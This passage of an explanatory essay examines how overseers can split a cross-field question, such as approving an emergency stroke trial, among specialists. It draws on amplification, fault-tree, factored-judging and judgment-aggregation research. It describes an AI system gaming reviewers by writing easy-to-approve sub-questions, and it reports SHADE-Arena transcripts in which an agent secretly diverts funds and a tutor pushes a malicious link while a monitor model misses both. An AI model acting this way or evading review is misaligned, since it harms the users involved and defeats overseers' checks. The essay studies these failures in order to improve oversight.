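*X* is now slightly better, so *H* and its copies give better answers in the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the human and the model also work together to inspect the model in training whenever it changes. In practice, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate the human's part, so the human has to divide fewer questions.

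They tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the system had to say where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items. To find its position after 32 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 16, then where an item starting there would be after 16 more. The system learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a system trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while the other system needed tens of millions of correct answers.

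We can infer little about the stroke trial from these results, because a hand-written program took the place of the human and every task had a known way to divide it. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. Their case that people can do so rests on an example and an analogy. In the example, a city compares two designs for a transit system by asking about usefulness, cost and risks, and then divides each of these further. Someone must still decide how to weigh delay against money, and Christiano and colleagues hope that the AI system will learn such value judgements from the way people combine the answers. The analogy is with human organisations, which often do better than any of their members.

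Critics object that understanding a problem does not divide into separate parts. People seldom begin with a good list of sub-questions. They try one, learn from the answer that it was the wrong thing to ask, and then think of a better one. This could matter if gains in understanding compound. Suppose each answer improves a person's understanding by a tenth. After ten answers, she understands 2.6 times as much. Somebody who works on the problem for years may gain only a ten-thousandth from each small question, but after 100,000 of them she understands about 22,000 times as much. Nobody can measure understanding like this, so the numbers are only illustrative. But giving the first person helpers improves her answers without giving her more rounds in which to learn what to ask.

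The objection is also that experts may not pass on what they notice outside their own part of the question. A neurologist who studies the drug's time window might notice that patients who live alone arrive late. That matters for reaching relatives and for judging whether results from patients with relatives apply to the rest. But the panel asked her only about the window, so she leaves it out of her report.

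Defenders reply that a person can ask her helpers how to approach the problem as well as about its parts. This helps, though giving good advice about the approach may require the same slowly built understanding. Christiano and colleagues also stress that the division doesn't have to be efficient. For training, it is enough if the sub-answers help at all, since even a 10% improvement gives *X* something better to imitate. The trained system also doesn't have to think in pieces. It learns only from the questions and the final answers, and it may find ways to treat the problem as a whole.

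Those last two replies work well for training but are much weaker for approval. A board that has to decide about one trial is not reassured by knowing that its judgement is 10% better than a single neurologist's. Also, in iterated amplification, the person who combines the answers can presumably understand them, but on a cross-field question that person is a novice in most of the fields involved.

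The objection has less force for oversight because the panel only has to check the answer and reasons the AI system has already written, which takes less trial and error than finding an answer. The main remaining difficulty is that the list of sub-questions may be incomplete.

### Noticing what the list leaves out

A well-known experiment using a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start suggests that people are bad at noticing such gaps (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, *Fault Trees*). The diagram was a fault tree, which engineers use to sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives some of the experiment's numbers.

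College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. One group saw six branches plus "all other problems". Two other groups each saw only three of the six, plus "all other problems". The instructions said that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "other". One of the shorter diagrams left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. If students had noticed the gap, they would have moved those causes to "other", raising its share to 46.8%, but the share only doubled. Students assigned roughly four-fifths of the missing branches' share to the remaining branches. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged that cars fail to start less often overall.

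Professional mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The results in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* are a little more encouraging, because people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still failed to adjust fully.

A panel told to search for omissions might do better than the mechanics, who were asked to estimate percentages. Still, the mechanics surely knew that ignitions fail. They lacked a prompt to think of it. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several explanations and found that people generally give too little weight to causes that don't come to mind. The problem got worse when people were unsure which branch a cause belonged to. Similarly, a lawyer and a statistician could each assume that the other was checking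 whether recruitment is feasible.

In emergency research, the equivalent of "all other problems" is "other relevant ethical concerns", which the regulation lets a review board cite to refuse a trial. The last row of the table copies this category. Judging by the evidence from cars, that row will catch far fewer concerns than it should.

A better check is to compare the list with sources that its author didn't use. Someone who worked only from the consent rule would miss the sponsor's duty to monitor the trial's progress. That duty is in another part of the same title of the Code of Federal Regulations, in *Emergency research under § 50.24 of this chapter*. *Element II.4*, guidance from the accreditation body AAHRPP, also refers to Defense Department rules and an international standard for clinical trials. According to UCSF, the parallel federal waiver excludes research on fetuses and in vitro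 fertilisation.

The way a list is divided can mislead people even when nothing is missing. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two branches. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes an explanation: people start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. The stroke trial needs every condition to hold, so in principle a condition's importance doesn't depend on how many rows it occupies. But a panel may still spend most of its time on paperwork if the list has five rows about paperwork and one about recruitment.

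### Who should divide the question

A generalist, such as an experienced administrator of the review board, is a natural choice to break the question into parts. She has seen many trials and has no stake in any one field, so she may notice where one specialist's answer affects another's. But she is also the most likely to leave out a condition that only a specialist would think of.

Specialists know more about what can go wrong in their own fields, and the experiments with fault trees suggest that this knowledge helps somewhat. But if three specialists divide the question themselves, they will probably produce three good lists without explaining how the lists connect. Their lists may also reflect their interests. For example, a neurologist might list ten medical items and only one legal item, "legal approval".

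The AI system under review is the cheapest source of sub-questions, and in some ways the best informed. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sufficiently sophisticated system might eventually take over finding useful ones. A capable model might take only seconds to suggest the recruitment problem, which neither the lawyer nor the neurologist would have thought of.

A system that overlooked recruitment in its answer will probably overlook it again when it divides the question. The panel then approves every part in good faith, and the omission remains. Training can make this worse. If a developer rewards a system when specialists approve its answers, and also lets it write the sub-questions, the system can earn the reward by writing sub-questions whose answers are easy to approve. It could replace "could the trial practicably be carried out without the waiver?" with "would the trial take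 longer without the waiver?". Any statistician would say yes, and the reply would look like support for the legal condition. Training would favour such wording even if the system didn't intend to deceive anyone.

A sensible compromise is for the generalist to draft the list from the rules before she reads the AI system's answer. The specialists write their own lists separately, so that hers doesn't limit what they consider, and she then merges all the lists. The AI system may propose additions, but only people may remove or reword a sub-question. Additions are less risky, but a system could still split one strong point into five and make it look weightier than it is, so the generalist should merge duplicates before the list goes to the panel.

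## What experiments on divided judging found

Researchers have tried divided judging on film reviews, novels, exam questions and records of AI agents at work. It did best on questions that were already chains of separate facts and worst where the answer depended on how the parts fitted together. In one experiment, the original question was lost entirely.

### One step of an argument at a time

In January 2020 Ought published an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument about a film review by the critic Roger Ebert. An "expert", meaning someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations, even when the claim was false. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

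The judges had not read the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all its subclaims were true. At least four people rated each step. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, under which the whole argument failed if any step failed.

The experiment used 49 arguments of about four steps each, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Under the most favourable settings, divided judging accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. That would suit an overseer who mainly fears approving bad answers, though the method rejected more than half of the good ones. If steps passed or failed independently, this means a sound step passed about four times in five.

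The results depend heavily on how several ratings of one step are merged and how high the merged rating must be. Ought chose both settings after seeing the data. It got the good result by taking almost the lowest rating of each step and passing the step if that rating was above 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which required the rating a quarter of the way up from the lowest to be above 50%, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read.

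Ought examined nine false claims that got through under the second rule. In eight, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The person writing the rebuttals could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation stated the flaw.

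Other errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations from a review called them "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review showed they were immature people in their twenties, but this evidence was scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could use only 200. Ought describes such cases as ones where P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1, where *S* is the claim, *q* is the quotation and *t* is the full text. A judge who sees only *q* can reason perfectly and still be wrong. The same could happen to a neurologist who reads that a drug works for six hours but doesn't see, forty pages later in the protocol, that the finding comes only from patients with mild strokes.

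Ought's staff wrote the claims and arguments, knew the experiment's purpose, and were told to pick claims that suited this kind of argument. Arguments with subclaims also did not clearly do better than arguments with only quotations, so the experiment gives no evidence that dividing a question further helps.

OpenAI applied a similar idea to training in 2021, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A model summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People could judge each summary against the passage or summaries it was based on, without reading the whole novel. The results were sensible, but they matched the quality of summaries written by people for only about one book in twenty. One weakness of the method is that a detail in chapter two may look trivial until chapter thirty, so a judge who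 sees only chapter two will approve a summary that leaves it out.

### Sending the difficult parts to people

In these early experiments, people did the judging, and the questions were divided according to a fixed structure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, instead let a model divide the questions and decide which parts needed a person.

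The researchers assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing collections, covering academic knowledge, factual research, long texts and the detection of deception. First, 420 people answered without special assistance, although they could search the web and use AI tools if they didn't rely on them exclusively. On the 952 questions in the main comparison, the majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model, GPT-5-mini.

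Xu and colleagues then took 191 questions on which the model was least confident and tried subtask delegation with 59 other people. It worked like this:

1. GPT-5-mini divided the question into subtasks, answered each one and stated its confidence from 0 to 1.
2. Any subtask with a confidence below 0.8 went to a person.
3. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers, its own and the person's, into a final answer.

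The model produced 8.9 subtasks per question on average and sent 20% of them to people. The table gives the number of correct answers on the 122 questions that Xu and colleagues kept for testing. Each human figure is based on majority votes, and the last column also includes questions from pilot rounds.

| Question set | Questions | People alone | Delegation | Model alone | Change from people alone, in points | Subtasks sent to people |
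|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | +10 | 49% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | +25 | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +18 | 33% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | −2 | 23% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | −41.7 | 21% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 0 | 6 | −57 | 4% |
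| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −17 | 2% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −100 | 13% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 | −6 | 20% |

The samples are tiny. The 10-point gain on FACTS Search and the 18-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam each amount to two questions. Over all 122 questions, delegation did worse than letting people judge on their own. The reasons for the individual results are more useful than the percentages.

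FACTS Search is the clearest success, because delegation beat both the people and the model. Its questions are chains of lookups, such as finding a politician who joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events. Each lookup can be done separately. The model identified the lookups in which it had low confidence, and a person with a search engine could complete them. In the two successes on Humanity's Last Exam, which concerned a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata and the permeability of textiles, the subtasks also gave people something definite to search for.

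The larger gain on QuALITY is less impressive than it looks, because the model sent people almost none of the subtasks and delegation scored exactly as well as the model alone. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the structure focusing attention on the relevant passages. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that delegation replaced people's answers with those of the model, which was better at reading long stories.

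Divided judging did badly on GPQA Diamond, producing only one correct answer. That question concerned a chemical synthesis that proceeds in a fixed order, so each step could be a subtask. The other questions required people to weigh several kinds of evidence together, for example to read a spectrum while working out a molecule's symmetry. On some of them, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, sent none to a person, and then combined its answers into a wrong conclusion. The drop in accuracy compared with people working alone is probably somewhat exaggerated. The correct option always came first in this set, and people chose the first option unusually often, which would have raised the scores of those who worked alone.

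On some logic puzzles in BIG-Bench, the model turned each character's statement into formal logic but never made solving the puzzle a subtask. It left that to the final step, where no person was involved. An overseer of the stroke trial could easily make the same mistake by collecting accurate reports from a neurologist, a lawyer and a statistician and leaving an assistant to combine them.

### How the original question disappeared

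Xu and colleagues summarise the deception results as a gain of zero points, which understates the problem. Delegation produced the wrong answer on all 17 transcripts, while people working alone got nine right. The question was whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious, yes or no, so random guessing would have got about half right.

In one SHADE-Arena transcript, an AI agent did routine office work and secretly moved funds to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini divided the transcript into 14 subtasks on matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification, but none on whether the agent was acting suspiciously. It answered all 14 confidently and sent none to a person. In another transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks on weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away.

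The model had divided the transcript by topic instead of dividing up the question the judge had to answer. Sending people only the parts the model was uncertain about made this worse. Checking a spreadsheet column is easy, so the model was confident and the column never went to a person who might have noticed the theft. A different confidence threshold would not have solved this. Xu and colleagues tried 39 measures of the model's confidence, and on the deception questions none was meaningfully better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

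A panel of specialists could miss the main question in the same way. Suppose the AI system's advice on the stroke trial cites eight favourable studies and leaves out four unfavourable ones. An overseer who divides the advice into separate claims might ask a neurologist whether it describes each study correctly, and the neurologist would say yes all eight times. Nobody would be asked whether the advice is slanted, which is what the overseer most needs to know.

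Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model what kind of task it is dividing, so that its subtasks for a suspicious transcript cover the assistant's conduct. They also propose using at most five or six subtasks and always including the one that settles the answer. Another idea is to show people the whole of a suspicious transcript, with the suspicious parts highlighted, instead of dividing it. For a human panel, the easiest protection is probably to have at least one person read the complete answer and judge the original question, in addition to those who judge parts.

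### What happens when people see the model's answers

It is unclear whether the people in this delegation experiment saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks. Xu and colleagues describe an interface that displayed the answers, but they say in discussing the results that participants worked without seeing them. This matters because they use the second account to explain why delegation did not lead people to rely too heavily on the model.

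In their other form of help, 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers to the same difficult questions, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came on questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily have been chance, and people still adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time.

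A larger follow-up shows the danger more clearly. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, most of them about safety issues such as deceptive assistants and unsafe plans for household robots. They also redesigned delegation so that the model, Gemini 3 Flash, had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it. The model could divide an unresolved subtask again, and the person reviewed the final answer.

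The question no longer disappeared. On SHADE-Arena, the majority answer was right 71.7% of the time with delegation, compared with roughly 60% without help. But Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so it is hard to say what the people added. The new instructions may have fixed the problem, but the earlier zero came from only six transcripts and a different model.

Across all questions, people's accuracy was 64.5% with delegation and 62.5% without help. The gain was small because delegation lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, and raised it by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right.

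On 1,000 typical questions, Gemini alone would get about 634 right and 366 wrong. People would correct about 132 of those errors without help, but only about 80 with delegation. Their score would still rise by about 20, because they would lose 52 corrections but gain about 73 right answers on questions Gemini also got right. But the overseer was paying people to correct Gemini's errors, and she could have obtained those 73 answers from Gemini alone.

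The main reason seems to be pre-filled answers. When the model was confident about a subtask, it filled in the answer, which the person could edit or leave. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in different countries, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People were supposed to supply what the model lacked, but they spent most of their time reading its answers.

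Shi and colleagues describe a case in which raters had to choose the better of two replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. All three raters working alone chose the reply that engaged with the user's point. The delegation interface asked which reply gave the more empathetic and detailed validation, then which was better overall, and had already filled in the other reply as the answer to both. All three raters who saw this chose that reply. The subtasks clearly steered them, but they may not have reasoned badly, because the "correct" answer is only the original user's preference and the raters did not see the earlier conversation.

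Pre-filled answers can also lead people to different wrong answers. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer and 60 years after a Danish producer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the interface showed only its subtasks. One rater started from a filled-in producer born in 1909, another from one born in 1863, and the third from a man born in 1839. Each chose a different director, and all three were wrong. The same could happen to a panel on the stroke trial if the form given to every specialist already contained a wrong therapeutic window.

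Showing people alternative answers did not help much either. In another part of the study, people saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with reasons but without confidence scores. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, accuracy was 20.6% with the candidates and 36.7% without them. When the model's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of people who picked from the list chose the right one on a question set about lying assistants, and 16% on a set about choosing the better of two replies.

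These comparisons are weaker than a proper trial because Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and cannot show that they assigned people at random. A small software error also silently discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers on CulturalBench at first because of how people had typed them. This accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on that set, and they corrected the error before reporting their results. Still, the pattern appeared with two models and two kinds of help, and it resembles what Recchia and colleagues saw when people researched GPT-4's wrong answers and grew more confident in them.

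Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, or giving them evidence without the model's verdict. Their study tested neither idea, but it cites an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw only the evidence. For a panel, this would mean sending specialists the sub-questions with the answers left blank, and showing them the AI system's reasoning only after each has committed to a view.

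### Deciding which questions need a person

Both studies also tested a simpler division, in which a whole question goes either to people or to the model. This could work well because people and models make different mistakes. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the model wrong on 85 of 952 questions. Always choosing correctly between them would have scored 77.8%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The best method they tried scored 69.3%. It sent only nine of those 85 questions to people, because the model was confidently wrong on most of the others.

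The mistakes seemed to follow a pattern. In conversations where an assistant was manipulating a user, people noticed social tricks, such as steering the talk towards a researcher's email address. The model was better at noticing technical threats, such as suspicious links. This suggests assigning cases by their content. Shi and colleagues wrote the patterns into instructions for a model that chose who should answer each question, but on their new collection this did no better on average than sending every question to the AI. They also tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

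An overseer therefore can't rely on a model to identify when it needs a specialist. Assigning sub-questions by field partly avoids this problem, because a legal sub-question goes to a lawyer however confident the model is.

### What lay raters cannot show

None of these experiments divided a question between people who knew different things. The participants in both 2026 studies were members of the public with some experience of rating AI output. The work on each question was split between the model and one person, who handled all the subtasks the model had left open. Others repeated that person's work so that their answers could be put to a vote. In Ought's experiment, several people shared an argument, but any of them could have taken any step.

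Some of the failures would probably affect specialists just as much. A fraud examiner can't report a theft if all the sub-questions are about spreadsheet columns, and a statistician can't weigh a fact on a page she never received. The poor results on GPQA Diamond are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues think the raters mostly lacked the knowledge and that experts would do better. A chemist very likely would, but she could also combine the evidence herself, which a specialist in only one field can't do when the evidence comes from both medicine and law.

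Pre-filled answers could affect specialists in either direction. A neurologist would probably spot a wrong therapeutic window because she has read the trials it came from. She lacks the background to spot a wrong definition of "authorised representative" in the next box, and her own answer may depend on it. The lay studies also leave out joint sub-questions, such as whether existing stroke treatments are "unsatisfactory".

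## How to combine the specialists' answers

After the specialists answer their sub-questions, someone has to combine the answers into one verdict. A panel that votes on everything can contradict itself even when every member is logical.

### Why majorities can contradict themselves

List (2005), in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, imagines three experts who report on air pollution in a large city. They have to judge three claims:

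- *p*: the average level of fine particles is above 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air.
- *If p then q*: air that polluted would put residents at significantly higher risk of lung and airway disease.
- *q*: the city's residents are in fact at significantly higher risk.

| | *p* | *If p then q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | True | True | True |
| Expert 2 | True | False | False |
| Expert 3 | False | True | False |
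| Majority | True | True | False |

Each expert's views are consistent. Expert 2 thinks the level is high but doesn't raise the risk, while Expert 3 thinks such a level would raise the risk but that the city hasn't reached it. But if the committee published the majority view on each claim, it would report that the air is above the limit, that air above the limit makes people ill, and that nobody is at increased risk.

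The problem first attracted attention in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes the original "doctrinal paradox", an example by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager in which three judges decide a contract case. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. If the judges split as the three experts did, a majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects liability.

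The panel's votes on the conditions can conflict with its vote on the conclusion by a wide margin. Suppose the stroke trial is lawful only if it meets four conditions, and the panel has five members. Four of them each doubt a different condition, and the fifth doubts none. The panel then accepts every condition by four votes to one, but judges the trial unlawful by the same margin.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

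List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules have the same problem. Their theorem applies to groups that judge claims linked in this way and must accept or reject each one without contradicting themselves. No method of combining the members' judgements can then satisfy all three of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of views that members could consistently hold (universal domain).
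- It gives every member's judgement equal weight (anonymity).
- It decides each claim using only the members' judgements on that claim, and uses the same rule for every claim (systematicity).

A group can avoid the contradiction by leaving some claims undecided. In the pollution example, any threshold above two-thirds would prevent the contradiction, but the experts would then decide none of the three claims. Giving up only the requirement of equal weight helps very little, because under a later theorem that List cites in *Collective Wisdom*, the only methods left are to adopt one fixed member's view on every claim or to adopt the opposite of that member's view on every claim.

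This is less of a problem for a cross-field panel than it sounds, because the panel has good reason to drop both equal weight and the uniform rule. A lawyer's view of stroke medicine shouldn't count as much as a neurologist's. But the panel can't safely drop universal domain, because specialists may disagree in ways nobody predicted.

### Three ways to reach a verdict

In the conclusion-based procedure, everyone votes on the final question and the group takes no position on the reasons. In the premise-based procedure, everyone votes on each premise and the group derives the conclusion by logic. The distributed premise-based procedure also derives the conclusion from the premises, but only the relevant specialists vote on each one. The pollution committee's verdict depends on which procedure it uses:

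| Procedure | *p* | *If p then q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion-based | No judgement | No judgement | False |
| Premise-based | True | True | True |
| Distributed, with Expert 1 on *p* and Expert 2 on the link | True | False | False |
| Distributed, with Expert 2 on *p* and Expert 3 on the link | True | True | True |

The last two rows differ only in who counts as the specialist. The choice of premises can also change the result. As List points out, if the committee voted on *p* and *q* and derived the link from them, it would conclude that the link is false. For the stroke trial, the regulation largely settles what the premises are. But *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that some problems can't be divided into premises and conclusions. Whether an AI system's advice is slanted may be one of them.

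Voting on premises also gives people a reason to misreport their views. List takes an example from the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which had to choose between one parliamentary chamber and two. The moderates wanted a stable regime and thought two chambers would provide it. The radicals also wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. The reactionaries thought two chambers would bring stability, which they didn't want. The assembly voted on the conclusion and rejected two chambers. Honest votes on the premises would have led it to accept two chambers, so either the radicals or the reactionaries could have gained by lying about one premise.

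Likewise, a neurologist who objects to the stroke trial on ethical grounds could stop it by declaring the animal studies inadequate. The overseer can make this less tempting by giving every specialist a place to record objections outside their own field.

### How often the verdict is right

In his jury theorem of 1785, Condorcet proved that if each voter is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. List applies the theorem to linked premises, and the same arithmetic works for small panels.

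Suppose again that the stroke trial depends on four conditions. A different specialist judges each one and is right 90% of the time, whether the condition holds or not. If the AI system's "yes" is correct, the panel approves it only when all four specialists are right, with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If exactly one condition fails, the panel wrongly approves the answer when the specialist judging that condition is wrong and the other three are right, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.07.

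With three independent specialists on each condition, a majority is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The panel then approves a correct answer with probability 0.972⁴, or 0.89.

| Specialists on each condition | Approves a correct answer | Approves an answer with one false condition |
|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 7.3% |
| Three | 89% | 2.6% |
| Five | 97% | 0.8% |
| One, plus two more if the first rejects the condition | 93% | 10.3% |

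In the last row, the two extra specialists can overrule the first only if they agree with each other. A correct answer then needs 4.8 judgements on average instead of twelve. But second opinions that the overseer seeks only after a rejection mostly turn rejections into approvals. This may be acceptable for a first screening, but not for deciding whether to experiment on unconscious patients.

A panel that approves an answer only when every condition is met will reject many good answers, and it will reject more as the number of conditions grows. If the twenty sub-questions listed earlier were all separate yes-or-no conditions, a panel with one specialist on each would approve a correct answer only 12% of the time. Three specialists on each would raise this to 57%. When the panel rejects an answer, the overseer can see which condition failed and recheck it without repeating the whole review.

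Voting on the conclusion makes these rejections more common. Suppose three generalists judge all four conditions and each is right 80% of the time on each one. Each generalist recognises a correct answer only 41% of the time, and a majority of the three does so only 37% of the time. Adding more people like them makes this worse, because each is more likely than not to reject a correct answer. If the same three people vote on the conditions instead, the panel approves 64% of correct answers. But it also approves about 7% of answers with one false condition, compared with 3% when they vote on the conclusion. List reaches the same general result and thinks voting on the conclusion is attractive only when the main aim is to avoid a false "yes", which may well be the hospital's aim.

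### When finer division pays

Dividing a question further gives each judge an easier task but creates more chances for a mistake. If judges get each of three parts right 90% of the time, they get all three right with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the overseer divides each part into three, judges can match that probability only if their error rate on each of the nine smaller parts is about 3.5% instead of 10%, since 0.9^(1/3) is about 0.9655. As a rule of thumb, dividing a part into *m* pieces helps only if the error rate on each piece is less than 1/*m* of the error rate on the original part.

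The requirement is stricter if the number of judgements is fixed. With nine judgements, the overseer could assign three specialists to each of the three original parts and get all three parts right 92% of the time. If she instead divided the question into nine smaller parts with one specialist each, each specialist would have to be right 99.1% of the time to match this. Some parts may be that easy, such as checking whether the sponsor has filed a separate application. Deciding whether existing treatments are "unsatisfactory" probably won't become that easy however it is divided.

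### When specialists beat a larger vote

Assigning people to separate premises means that fewer vote on each. List calculates how much more reliable they must become to make up for this. With two premises and 50 people who are each right 60% of the time, assigning 25 people to each premise is better than having all 50 vote on both if specialising raises each person's reliability above 63.93%.

| Reliability without specialising | Needed with 2 premises and 50 people | Needed with 3 premises and 51 people | Needed with 4 premises and 52 people |
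|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52.81% | 53.43% | 53.94% |
| 60% | 63.93% | 66.82% | 69.15% |
| 75% | 83.15% | 87.76% | 90.98% |

The required gain is small when people start near chance, because even a large vote among them contains little information. It is much larger when they start at 75%, because a vote among 50 such people is almost certain to be right.

Panels of 50 specialists are rare, but small groups follow the same pattern. If nine people are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 73% of the time. Three specialists match this if each is right about 66% of the time.

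Adding votes helps only if the voters do better than chance, which favours specialists on cross-field questions. Unaided people did little better than chance in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, whereas a neurologist should easily do better than chance on a question about stroke drugs. Non-specialists can even do worse than chance when they share a misunderstanding, such as reading "practicably" as an administrative formality. Adding more of their votes then makes the result worse.

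### When every specialist rejects the verdict

Letting specialists decide their own fields can produce a verdict that none of them believes. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes a committee on climate change. Half its members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold (*p*), and the other half on whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming (*if p then q*).

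| | *p* | *If p then q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on *p* | True | False | False |
| Experts on the link | False | True | False |
| Result of deferring to each group in its own field | True | True | True |

A committee can unanimously reject a claim that follows from deferring to each group of specialists in its own field. Dietrich and List prove that this can happen whenever the claims are sufficiently connected. For such claims, no method can at once handle every combination of consistent views, give two or more people the final say on different claims, respect every unanimous judgement and always avoid contradiction. The same is true when groups, rather than individuals, have the final say. Asking for probabilities doesn't remove the conflict, since specialists may be certain of their answers.

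Dietrich and List also identify ways to avoid the conflict. It doesn't arise if even one member defers to each of the others in that person's field, because the member's view of the conclusion then follows from the specialists' judgements. It also doesn't arise if a member takes no position outside her own field, or if the fields don't bear on each other, though the last is rare in practice and never true of a cross-field question. Otherwise the group has to overrule either its specialists or its unanimous view. Dietrich and List say that for factual questions the better choice depends on how competent people are inside and outside their fields, and on whether their judgements are independent.

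Suppose a trial is lawful only if a medical condition and a legal condition both hold, and each has a 50% chance of holding before anyone assesses it. The neurologist thinks the medical condition holds but the legal one fails, and the lawyer thinks the legal condition holds but the medical one fails. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% outside it, and all four judgements are independent. The odds that the medical condition holds are then (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6), or 6 to 1, and the legal condition has the same odds. Both hold with probability (6/7)², or 73%, so the trial is probably lawful even though both specialists would conclude that it is unlawful. The answer changes only if they are right more than about 79% of the time outside their fields.

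The overseer should therefore usually trust each specialist on their own field, but ask why they reject the conclusion before overruling them. If the neurologist objects only because of her reading of the law, the lawyer can answer her. If both are uneasy because the trial would enrol people who have refused such treatment in the past, the list of conditions may be missing one, and trusting each specialist on their own field won't reveal it. It makes sense to collect everyone's view of the whole answer separately, and to treat a unanimous "no" as a reason to recheck the list rather than as a vote.

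### Combining probabilities

A yes-or-no vote discards specialists' doubts. If twenty specialists are each 95% sure that their condition holds, all twenty will vote yes, and the premise-based procedure will approve the answer. But if the conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the answer is probably wrong.

Asking for probabilities preserves that information, but somebody still has to know how the premises are related. With four premises at 90% each, the conclusion has a probability of 66% if they are independent. If they are related, it could be anywhere between 60% and 90%. The overseer can narrow this range by asking each specialist how likely their premise is if the earlier ones hold, then multiplying the answers. But a lawyer may need some medical knowledge to answer such a question.

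The order of the steps also matters, much as it does with votes. Suppose one specialist gives two independent premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Each thinks the conclusion is 9% likely to be true. If the overseer averages their probabilities for each premise before multiplying, she gets 25%. Averaging this way is reasonable only if neither specialist knows more than the other about either premise. If each is the expert on the premise they rated at 90%, the overseer should multiply those two figures, which gives 81%.

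### Giving better judges more weight

Specialists in the same field also differ in skill. For independent yes-or-no votes, List cites a result that each vote's weight should be proportional to log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the voter's reliability. A specialist who is right 90% of the time then outweighs two who are right 70% of the time, but not three. Someone who only guesses gets no weight.

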